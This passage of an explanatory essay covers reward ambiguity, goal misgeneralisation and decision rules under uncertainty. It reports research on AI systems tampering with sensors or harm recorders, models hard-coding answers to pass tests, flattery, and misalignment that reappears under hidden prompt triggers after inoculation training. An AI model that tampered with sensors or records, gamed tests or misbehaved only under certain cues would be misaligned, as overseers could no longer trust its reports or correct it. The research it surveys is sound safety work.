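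The certificate also covers only permitted interventions. An engineer who forbids removing the bulb because that might cause the disaster may still find a safer experiment, such as stopping the pump during a planned shutdown and watching the lamp. If no safe experiment can distinguish the models, those that still fit the data can predict different outcomes for the dangerous action.

### Many goals behind the same behaviour

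A *reward function* gives a number to each state or step, and an optimal agent behaves so as to collect the largest total. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards, from behaviour to the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and found that there is a large set of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition. A policy π is optimal for the rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

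(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the observed policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the observed policy. The condition therefore means that taking action a instead of the policy's action never leads, on average, to better states. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition for any behaviour, and any positive multiple of a reward that satisfies it does too.

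Some of this ambiguity does no harm. Suppose that a courier earns 10 for reaching a customer through the station and 5 for going through the park, with γ = 0.9. A second reward function pays 18 for entering the station and −10 for going on from there to the customer. It looks like the reward of somebody who loves stations and hates delivering parcels, but the discounted total for that route is 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as 0.9 × 10 under the first. This is *potential shaping*, which replaces a reward R₁ with

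R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where action a leads from state s to state s′, and Φ is any number attached to each state, with zero for end states. In the example Φ is 20 for the station and 0 elsewhere. Whatever shaping adds when the agent enters a state, it takes back when the agent leaves. Shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor, so a learner that wants only to act well there need not know which version is true.

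Other ambiguities are harmless only until the environment changes. Suppose opening a valve sends waste to a tank half the time and into a river half the time. One reward function gives 10 for the tank and 0 for the river, and another gives 100 for the tank and −90 for the river. Both average 5, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. If the learner then works at a plant where the valve always leads to the river, opening it is worth 0 under the first function and −90 under the second. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Wherever an action's possible results have changed, one can pick any expected value for that action and find a reward function that produces it and still explains the old behaviour perfectly. The theorem requires rewards that depend on where an action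 leads, as they do for many catastrophes.

Watching the same person in different environments removes much of this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that chooses partly at random in a known way. With 10 states and 4 actions, the agent has 40 unknown rewards. Its behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the four actions must add up to 1 in each state, so 10 remain free. They show that observing the same goals under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can fix the reward up to a constant. Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose any rules for moving between a fixed set of states. The experimenter can then recover the reward, except for its unit and zero point, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically, provided the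 reward is not constant.

The form of the data also matters. Comparisons made without mistakes reveal only the order of the outcomes. In the opening disk example, the order is 10, then 0, then −L, whether L is 20 or 20 million, so perfect comparisons of those outcomes cannot show how bad the catastrophe is. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons with the right kind of noise can carry more information. Under the usual model, a person prefers the better of two outcomes with a probability that rises with the difference in value, for example 73 per cent for a difference of 1 and 95 per cent for a difference of 3. The error rate then reveals the size of the difference. This works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form, and it takes a very large number of comparisons when the difference is as large as a catastrophe.

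### A rational planner and an anti-rational one

All these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

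Suppose that Maria locks her front door every night. At least three pairs fit.

| What Maria wants | How she chooses | What she does | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked +1, unlocked −1 | Takes the best option | Locks | Locking the door |
| Locked −1, unlocked +1 | Takes the worst option | Locks | Unlocking it |
| Nothing either way | Locks regardless | Locks | Nothing in particular |

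Watching Maria in more places would not separate the hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy if the planner is unrestricted.

However an assistant behaves, some reward function fits everything it has seen and gives it at least half the worst possible regret. If the results of its actions range from −1 to 1 and it achieves 0.4 under the supposed goal, its regret is 0.6. Under the opposite goal it has achieved −0.4, so its regret is 1.4. The two regrets always add up to 2, the full range, so at least one of them must be 1 or more.

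Preferring simpler explanations, as most people would suggest, may not rule out the anti-rational story, however contrived it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of goal and planner. Turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one for the goal and one for the planner. If they added five bits to the program, a simplicity prior would favour the sensible pair by only 32 to 1, and the choice of programming language could reverse even that.

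Preferring simpler explanations may even favour the useless ones. Any program that contains Maria's goal and planner can produce her behaviour with one more step, applying the planner to the goal. The shortest program that produces her behaviour is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one that contains her goal and planner. A few more lines turn it into a complete but useless explanation, such as "she does this whatever she wants" or "all she wants is to do exactly what she does". So the useless explanations are about as short as any explanation can be.

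A sensible account has to describe her mistakes in detail. For instance, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is much longer, citing the complexity of human bias and the long failure to find a simple theory of it. The result about the opposite goal does not depend on this conjecture, and it is more worrying because an assistant that adopted the opposite goal would work against the person.

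The theorem concerns behaviour, so evidence from inside the person or program might still help. In another of their examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want him to like her and have guessed from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two goals are opposites in that hand. A programmer who could read Alice's algorithm would see whether it calls when the estimated chance of winning is high or when it is low, but would have to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that.

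### What an observer has to assume

People infer one another's wishes all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone. A learner also needs such assumptions, and the practical question is how weak they can be.

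The most common choice is *noisy rationality*, which assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the anti-rational planner. The assumption works badly when people make systematic errors, because the learner will interpret a repeated mistake as a preference. For example, if someone is always late because they underestimate how long journeys take, the learner would infer that they like arriving late.

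A more specific approach is to model what the person believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes praised the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if it was gripping it. A learner that takes this praise at face value will learn to put the hand in front of the ball, but one that knows what the evaluators believed can infer that they were praising grasping.

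Lang and Forré treat a score as a sum over features, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. Suppose the features are "hand near ball", worth h, and "ball grasped", worth g. If the evaluator believes in every video that both are present or neither is, the learner can infer only h + g from the scores. If that total is 10, grasping could be worth 10 or 0. A video in which the evaluator believes the hand is near the ball but not grasping it gives the learner h, and subtracting h from the total gives g. In general, the ambiguity disappears if adding and scaling the combinations of features the evaluator believes in can produce every combination that can really occur. The result is theoretical, and it needs a good model of the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré propose building one from large AI models, so the method would depend partly on whether those models represent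 human beliefs correctly.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, find that decisions made under uncertainty can be useful evidence of a person's preferences. No official would quarantine a traveller who certainly does not have a dangerous disease, so we can learn how an official weighs freedom against public health only from less certain cases. Let c be the loss from quarantining a healthy traveller and 1 − c the loss from releasing an infected one. If the probability of infection is q, quarantine has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and release has one of q(1 − c), so quarantine is better when q is greater than c. If an official quarantines at a 10 per cent risk but not at 5 per cent, c lies between 0.05 and 0.10, which means the official considers releasing an infected traveller between 9 and 19 times as bad as detaining a healthy one.

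The number of decisions needed is inversely proportional to both the margin of error allowed and the density of cases near the threshold. For a catastrophe, the threshold may be a tiny probability, and a learner will seldom see people make deliberate choices near it. Laidlaw and Russell can also recover c from some imperfect decision-makers, such as a doctor who ignores part of a patient's record but uses the rest as well as possible. This does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the model assumes that people prefer correct decisions to incorrect ones, but it shows how much a learner can infer with that one plausible assumption.

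### Harm that occurred and harm that somebody recorded

The same difficulty arises when a learner must learn what counts as harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare two hypotheses about the harm entries in a learner's data. In one, an entry appears when harm has occurred; in the other, it appears when the recording system registers harm. As long as the recorder works, both hypotheses predict the same data.

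Suppose that a chemical plant's safety system starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "occurred". After ten thousand days of accurate records, the odds are still 9 to 1. Then somebody disables the recorder, and the log shows no harm even though the pressure gauge shows an obvious leak. If this entry had a probability of 0.01 under "occurred", which allows for a clerical error, and 0.99 under "recorded", the odds are now 9 × 0.01/0.99, or 1 to 11. The learner has updated correctly but moved away from the truth, because its data come from the recorder and "recorded" better predicts what the recorder logs.

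Waiting therefore does harm here, because the first situation that distinguishes the hypotheses will favour the wrong one. Labelling more cases correctly does not help either. A second, independent recorder would make tampering harder, but the rival hypothesis could then become "both recorders register harm".

Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both hypotheses and heeding the more cautious one, and they prove a bound on harm for this approach. If the learner sets a low enough threshold for keeping a hypothesis, both will, with high probability, still be in the set for as long as the recorder has worked. If tampering itself counts as harm under "occurred", the learner can refuse to take part in the first attempt. The protection has to work that first time, because a successful attempt produces evidence against "occurred", the hypothesis that would have led the learner to refuse the next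 one. The protection also requires "occurred" to start with a prior above zero.

### Two mechanisms behind one measurement

Keeping the hypothesis "harm occurred" is useful only if the learner can work out what it implies for a particular action. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, considers whether this is always possible in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* It imagines a powerful model that predicts sensor readings. Some actions lead to pictures of smiling people because the people are happy, and others lead to identical pictures because somebody has tampered with the cameras. ARC hopes that, because the reasons differ, the model's internal computation will also differ in a way that an efficient procedure can detect.

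Its hardest example comes from prime numbers. The *Fermat test* checks a number n by raising a smaller number a to the power n and dividing the result by n. The number passes if the remainder is a. Seven passes with a = 3, because 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Every prime passes for every choice of a. So does a rare kind of composite, the Carmichael numbers, but for a different reason. One of them is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560, so 561 passes for every a and the test doesn't reveal its factors.

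Suppose someone knows only the Fermat test and uses it to search for a large "prime" with some further property. If that property is rare among primes and common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a planner that searches for actions with good predicted readings may find tampering if tampering is easier than doing the task.

A better test for primes uses the fact that if n is prime, the only numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. Since 67² is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, 561 cannot be prime. The *Rabin–Miller test* looks for numbers like 67 efficiently. It is encouraging that the two reasons for passing the Fermat test can be told apart. But people knew the Fermat test for a long time before anyone found the better tests in the 1970s, and ARC knows of no automatic way to get from one to the other. A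 training procedure might likewise find a good predictor but no test for tampering.

ARC has no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can tell apart. But it puts the chance at only about 20 per cent that efficient methods can always tell distinct mechanisms apart, in a sense strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. That claim would cover an enormous range of computations, and nobody has yet defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for a failed search for counterexamples to be much evidence.

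If the claim is false, rewarding a model for honest answers would not be enough, since training cannot produce a test that no efficient program can perform. Reading the model's internals would fail for the same reason. The approach of Bengio and colleagues could also fail, because a learner might keep "harm occurred" as a hypothesis without being able to compute how probable harm was.

ARC's fallback is to make tampering harder than the intended task by using many redundant sensors and having other AI systems look for weaknesses in them. ARC thinks this could work for a long time, but worries about a world in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could and only physical defences stop them. The defences also depend on what the model treats as a sensor reading. If a reading is whatever ends up in a dataset, an AI system could leave every camera alone and alter the files afterwards.

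## Can training be arranged so that the hypotheses come apart before deployment?

A designer who controls the training data can create situations where the hypotheses make different predictions, rather than wait for them to occur. For example, moving the coin in CoinRun exposed the proxy goal without harming anybody. The researchers already knew which proxy to test for, but designers usually don't, so much of the research is about finding the distinguishing situations automatically.

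### An adversary that looks for regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues train the agent against an adversary that picks the situations in which the agent has the most regret.

Their definitions concern *levels*, such as the individual mazes in a game, and *return*, the total reward in a level, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is "possibly C-distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return under the intended goal. The definition says "possibly" because another policy that is optimal for the proxy may do well on the intended goal by luck. For example, a mouse heading for the corner of a maze may have two equally short routes, only one of which passes the cheese.

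Their running example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one training maze out of 100, and reaching it is worth 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner still averages at least 0.99. If training tolerates a shortfall of 0.02 from perfect play, this mouse is good enough.

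Theorem 1, the earlier result about average-reward training, generalises the example. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share in use, and ε the shortfall allowed in training. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that comes within ε of the best average return in training but, in use, pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than βC short of the best average return. The proof takes a policy that is optimal for the proxy everywhere and does badly on the intended goal wherever the two goals diverge. This policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With C = 0.8 and β = 0.9, it loses more than 0.72 in use. Such a policy can therefore pass training, but the theorem doesn't show that training will produce one.

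Training for *minimax expected regret* has a different target:

minimise, over policies π, the maximum over level mixtures Λ of G(π; Λ)

Here G is the policy's expected regret on a mixture of levels. The corner-seeking mouse does badly by this measure because the adversary can choose a mixture made up entirely of mazes with the cheese far from the corner. Theorem 2 states that if a policy's maximum expected regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of the available levels it meets there. This is because a policy that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every one, so the smallest achievable maximum is 0, and a policy within ε of that has an expected regret of at most ε on every mixture.

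The guarantee is weaker for an agent that can't observe everything relevant, since some regret may be unavoidable. In the disk example, the maintenance program can't observe what the disk holds, and even asking has a regret of 1.

An adversary that looked for low reward would be less useful. If some mazes wall off the cheese, it could keep presenting those, and the mouse would learn nothing because every policy scores 0 there. Regret in such a maze is also 0, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirm that training against the lowest reward can leave the learner pursuing the proxy goal when some levels offer little reward under any policy.

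### What happened in the mazes

Nobody can search every mixture of levels, so the experiments used approximations. The team built three maze games and varied the share of levels that distinguish the hypotheses from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training drew levels at random from each fixed mixture.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
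|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun would therefore have been too little in two of these games.

The researchers compared this with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also randomly edits its stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high regret. Both methods must estimate the best possible return in each level, and in practice they use the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the true best return with an algorithm that solves the maze.

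In most cases, regret-based training raised the share of distinguishing levels well above their natural rate, and the agents learned the intended goal where ordinary training had failed. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when distinguishing levels naturally made up 1 per cent of the total. ACCEL with the true best return succeeded in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When there were no distinguishing levels, replay alone could not help. ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, for example by moving the cheese.

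The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent was unlikely to get a high return on the distinguishing levels by chance. Suppose each chest is worth 1, and the agent opens one of the three and has never opened more. The estimated regret is then 1 − 1 = 0, while the true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. The adversary therefore fails to select the levels the agent most needs, and ACCEL's greater freedom to edit levels seems only to have made this worse.

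This is a general weakness of the approach, because a designer who already knew the best policy for every level would have little need to train one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that poor estimates can also lead the adversary to choose levels where the agent fails only because of randomness. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), Mead, Lacerda and colleagues report that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. Their own estimate, combined with a new level generator, consistently outperformed existing methods, so at least part of the problem looks fixable.

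### Predictors that are not allowed to agree

For a classifier, unlabelled data may already contain examples on which the hypotheses disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a way to find them. In its hypothetical example, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so classifying by animal and classifying by background both fit every label.

Their network has a shared body and two or more output layers, called heads, which make separate predictions. Every head learns to label the training photographs correctly, but training also penalises the heads for making related predictions on unlabelled photographs from the setting where the classifier will work. Some of these photographs may show a cow on sand. A person then labels the few photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right.

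The penalty is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions, which is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help in guessing the other's. Rewarding disagreement would work less well, because a head could disagree every time by reversing the other's prediction while still relying on the same feature. Suppose 100 new photographs are split evenly among the four combinations of animal and background. A head that predicts from the animal and a head that predicts from the background agree on 50 of them, and the penalty is zero. The penalty is highest when two heads both predict from the background and agree on all 100, or when one of them reverses the other's predictions and they agree on none. A further term stops a head from giving every new photograph the same label.

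Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds, with every training waterbird in front of water and every landbird in front of land. The method was 82.4 per cent accurate on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. Two networks trained independently in the usual way reached 34.8 per cent on the same measure, and using extra labels to choose between such networks raised this only to 36.0 per cent. The labels therefore help only if training has already produced a good predictor to choose. With four labels from the new setting, the method beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. It also reached 90.4 per cent on tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital, against 86.7 per cent for the best of five rivals. But on a set of celebrity photographs where the misleading correlation was incomplete, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent, while a rival tuned with information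 about the groups reached 81.1 per cent.

Later work found that the method's success depends heavily on the unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the misleading feature agreed with the true one in that data. The method worked best when they agreed half the time, as in the example of 100 photographs. D-BAT, a competing method that trains its predictors to disagree on every new example, worked best when the features always conflicted. When the rate of agreement moved away from these ideal levels, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. When the features always agreed in the unlabelled data too, both methods could pick between them only by chance, because no example distinguished them.

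Switching from the best network design or pretraining method to the second best lowered performance by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled data that made one design succeed and left another no better than chance, then reverse the result with different data. Training more than two heads did not meaningfully improve performance.

*CoinRun* applied the same idea to an agent's goal. The company Aligned AI let its agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and its algorithm produced two candidate reward functions that matched "get the coin" and "go right". A person then saw one picture of success under each and chose the coin. After further training on that goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.7 per cent of new levels, up from 59.1 per cent for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, collected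 it in 65.4 per cent. The improvement from a single human choice is encouraging, but the algorithm is proprietary and the paper tests it on only one game.

### Giving bad behaviour another explanation

A designer who can't produce situations that distinguish the hypotheses may still be able to change which one training favours. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, training on insecure code caused far less misalignment when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code. Two groups turned this into a method in October 2025. They add an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then remove it before deployment.

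Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, using the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) "You always speak in Spanish". Without that prompt, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. Their explanation is that the prompt already makes Spanish answers likely, so learning to produce them requires less change to the model's general habits. The prompt doesn't ask for capitals, so the model still has to learn to use them.

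Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misalignment that models developed from insecure code and two other datasets, although they still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. The prompt had to describe the unwanted trait, and a similar prompt that did not mention the flaws in the code had no effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the method reduced unwanted behaviour in all four settings they tried: code that cheats its tests, reliance on a misleading correlation in restaurant reviews, flattery and abusive replies. In one test, every training example was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. With two of the four prompts, the trained model still wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Prompts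 that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five comparisons. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked against flattery, but was much less effective when "Behave" was replaced with "Respond".

The designer must also know in advance what the bad behaviour is, which regret-based training does not require. If every training example contains the same request for malice, the method also creates a new ambiguity, because the data fit both "misbehave when asked to" and "misbehave whenever there is an instruction of roughly this kind".

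Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models often learn something like the broader rule. After inoculation against insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under innocent system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model and one trained on secure code did not. In another experiment, training data led GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question asked for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time in that format. Inoculated models almost never did so by default, but did so nearly 100 per cent of the time when given the training prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!",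 the rate was 0 per cent for some random seeds and 90 per cent for others.

Even the models trained on insecure code that users had asked for sometimes gave misaligned answers. When Dubiński and colleagues framed the questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 did so 7.1 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 0.3 per cent.

Training on a model's own outputs reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers it wrote itself, it later gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time when shown the training prompt, against 21.6 per cent when another model had written the trivia answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. This may partly explain why Anthropic reported a 75 to 90 per cent reduction in emergent misalignment when it used the method in its own reinforcement learning, though its tests also left out the training prompt.

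Other researchers have tried to confine the bad behaviour more tightly. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small addition to the model that was removed before use. This left substantially fewer unexpected triggers for the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) instead tied the behaviour to an invented marker, with less success. On one set of questions, the misalignment rate was 21 per cent by default and 51 per cent with the marker present, but it also rose to 38 per cent when the prompt mentioned a sandbox and 43 per cent when it mentioned a simulation.

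### Searching for catastrophes directly

When the designer mainly wants to prevent catastrophes, the adversary can search for catastrophes instead of regret. Suppose the designer can consult an *oracle* during training, a person or system that judges whether a transcript is catastrophic. A transcript is the full record of what an agent observed and did, and it counts as catastrophic if the agent made a disastrous decision after observations it could plausibly encounter. The oracle can judge invented transcripts, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. After deployment, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

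With unlimited computing power, the designer could run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever the oracle found a catastrophic transcript, the designer would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. A competent learner would eventually stop making catastrophic decisions. But an environment that can present any of 10 observations at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, which is far too many to try.

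Adversarial training replaces the full search with a second learner that acts as the environment. It earns +1 for provoking a catastrophe and −1 for failing to. The agent starts a real episode only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. Even 1,000 failures in a row are compatible with a catastrophe rate of about 0.3 per cent per game, if the games are independent. The designer therefore has to hope that the adversary is much better than the real world at provoking catastrophes.

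The scheme also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. That can't be true if the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, because some environments will cause a catastrophe however the agent acts. The designer must either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle judge the agent's decisions given what the agent could have known.

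Invented situations may also differ recognisably from real ones, in which case "avoid catastrophes" and "avoid catastrophes in situations like the training ones" fit all the adversary's examples equally well. The work on inoculation shows that language models can learn behaviour that depends on such cues. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. Its misalignment rate was below 0.4 per cent on standard questions, but 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A tester who didn't know about the insecure code would have had little reason to try that format.

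### When the deciding feedback is wrong

Besides generating the right situations, the designer has to specify the right behaviour in them. Theorem 2 holds for whatever reward function the designer supplies. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for reaching the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. A mouse that goes for the cheese then has regret close to 1 in those mazes, so the adversary will present them more often, and training will teach the mouse to go to the corner, with the same guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they assume a reliable reward in distinguishing levels, and acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

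In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, the labels have the same role. Suppose that two heads disagree on every photograph a person labels, and that each label has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A single label selects the wrong head 10 per cent of the time. The majority of 15 labels selects the wrong head only if at least eight are wrong, which happens about once in 30,000 times. But if the labellers all share a mistaken belief about the disputed cases, their errors are not independent, and 15 labels are hardly better than one. The chemical plant's harm recorder had the same problem.

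The hardest cases for a catastrophe oracle are those where the agent is more capable than the people judging its plans, because a disastrous plan may look harmless to them. One answer is to give the judges AI assistants, so that together they understand more than the agent does. But the designer then needs some other reason to trust the assistants, because their own training may not have ruled out the same hypotheses.

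## Which action do the main decision rules recommend?

An agent may have to act before the data or the training has ruled out the catastrophic hypothesis. It then needs a *decision rule*, which turns the possible payoffs, and usually some probabilities, into a choice. In the disk example, the maintenance program can proceed with the wipe, hold, or ask a question, which lowers its payoff by 1. Suppose L, the loss from wiping the hospital's only records, is 50. Four standard rules then disagree, and each of the three actions is best under at least one of them.

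### Four rules applied to the disk

Expected value weights each payoff by its probability. Proceeding is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, asking is worth 8.9 and holding is worth 0, so the program should proceed.

*Maximin* ignores the probabilities and picks the action with the best worst case. Proceeding could lose 50 and asking could lose 1, but holding can't lose anything, so the program should hold.

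*Minimax regret* picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Proceeding has a regret of 50 if B is true, and holding has a regret of 10 if A is true. Asking has a regret of 1 either way, so the program should ask. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their maze agents with this objective.

*Maxmin expected utility* is for an agent that can justify only a set of priors, not a single one. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gave the rule its standard form. The agent finds each action's lowest expected value across the set and picks the action for which this value is highest. Suppose the program can justify only that the probability of B lies between 0.001 and 0.05. Both risky actions have their lowest expected value when the probability is 0.05. Proceeding is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7.0, and asking is worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 1 = 8.5,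 so the program should ask.

| Rule | What it compares | Proceed | Hold | Ask | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average payoff, with B at 0.01 | 9.4 | 0 | 8.9 | Proceed |
| Maximin | Worst payoff | −50 | 0 | −1 | Hold |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 50 | 10 | 1 | Ask |
| Maxmin expected utility | Worst average, with B from 0.001 to 0.05 | 7.0 | 0 | 8.5 | Ask |

The choice also depends on L. Under expected value, proceeding is worth 9.9 − 0.01L, which falls below the 8.9 for asking once L passes 100. With L = 10,000, proceeding is worth −90.1, while asking is still worth 8.9. For any probability p of hypothesis B, asking has a higher expected value than proceeding when p × L is greater than 1, the amount that asking subtracts from the payoff. The next table gives the loss above which each rule no longer recommends proceeding, with and without somebody to ask.

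| Rule | Limit on L if the agent can ask | Limit on L if it can only proceed or hold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100 | 990 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 20 | 190 |
| Minimax regret | 1 | 10 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 |

Once L is above 100, an agent that can ask will do so under every rule except maximin. The choice of rule therefore matters most when nobody can answer, or when getting an answer would use up nearly all of the action's benefit.

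### The argument for averaging

The main argument for expected value is that anyone whose choices are consistent already follows it. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) makes this precise. It lists conditions that a person's choices should satisfy, and proves that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if they assigned one probability to each event and one *utility* (a number for how good it is) to each outcome, and maximised expected utility. The payoffs in the disk example are already utilities.

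One condition is that the person can rank any two actions, and does so consistently, so if they rank I above II and II above III, they rank I above III. Another is that they never choose an action that does worse than an alternative whatever happens. A third is that the size of a prize doesn't affect which event they would rather stake it on.

The most disputed condition is the *sure-thing principle*. It requires a person comparing two actions to ignore any event in which both have the same payoff. For example, suppose the disk may already have failed, in which case wiping it and leaving it alone have the same payoff. Whether that payoff is 0 or 1,000 should not affect whether the program proceeds or holds. Savage wrote that he knew of hardly any other principle of decision that people accept so readily.

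Savage's theorem doesn't determine which probabilities a person should start with. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009) that a person who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can ignore all the medical evidence without violating any of Savage's conditions. They argue that it can be more rational to admit having no basis for a probability than to make one up. Their example is a health official deciding on a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, at unknown rates. The official could pick a number for each rate and base the decision on them as if they were known, but could hardly defend this to the parents of a child who died.

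The disk program is in the official's position. With L = 50, it should proceed at a probability of 0.01 for B and ask at 0.03, and by assumption no data favour either figure. Assigning equal probabilities gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a lecture entitled "Cydophines and Abordites" and a listener who knows neither word. The listener might give a probability of one half to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. But cydophines could also include all the abordites, partly overlap with them, or be entirely separate from them, and if these four possibilities are equally probable, the claim has a probability of one quarter.

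Averaging also has trouble with very small probabilities of very large losses. Suppose that on one hypothesis wiping the disk would cause a loss of 10¹⁵, and the program gives that hypothesis a probability of 10⁻¹². The expected loss is 1,000, so the program should hold if it can't ask. If the probability were 10⁻¹⁵, the expected loss would be only 1 and the program should proceed. The decision therefore depends on a factor of a thousand, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities that precisely. A defender of averaging can fairly reply that a real chance of such a loss deserves that much weight. But the same arithmetic applies to gains, so a far-fetched hypothesis on which wiping the disk does enormous good could outweigh the danger to the hospital.

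### Ellsberg's urns

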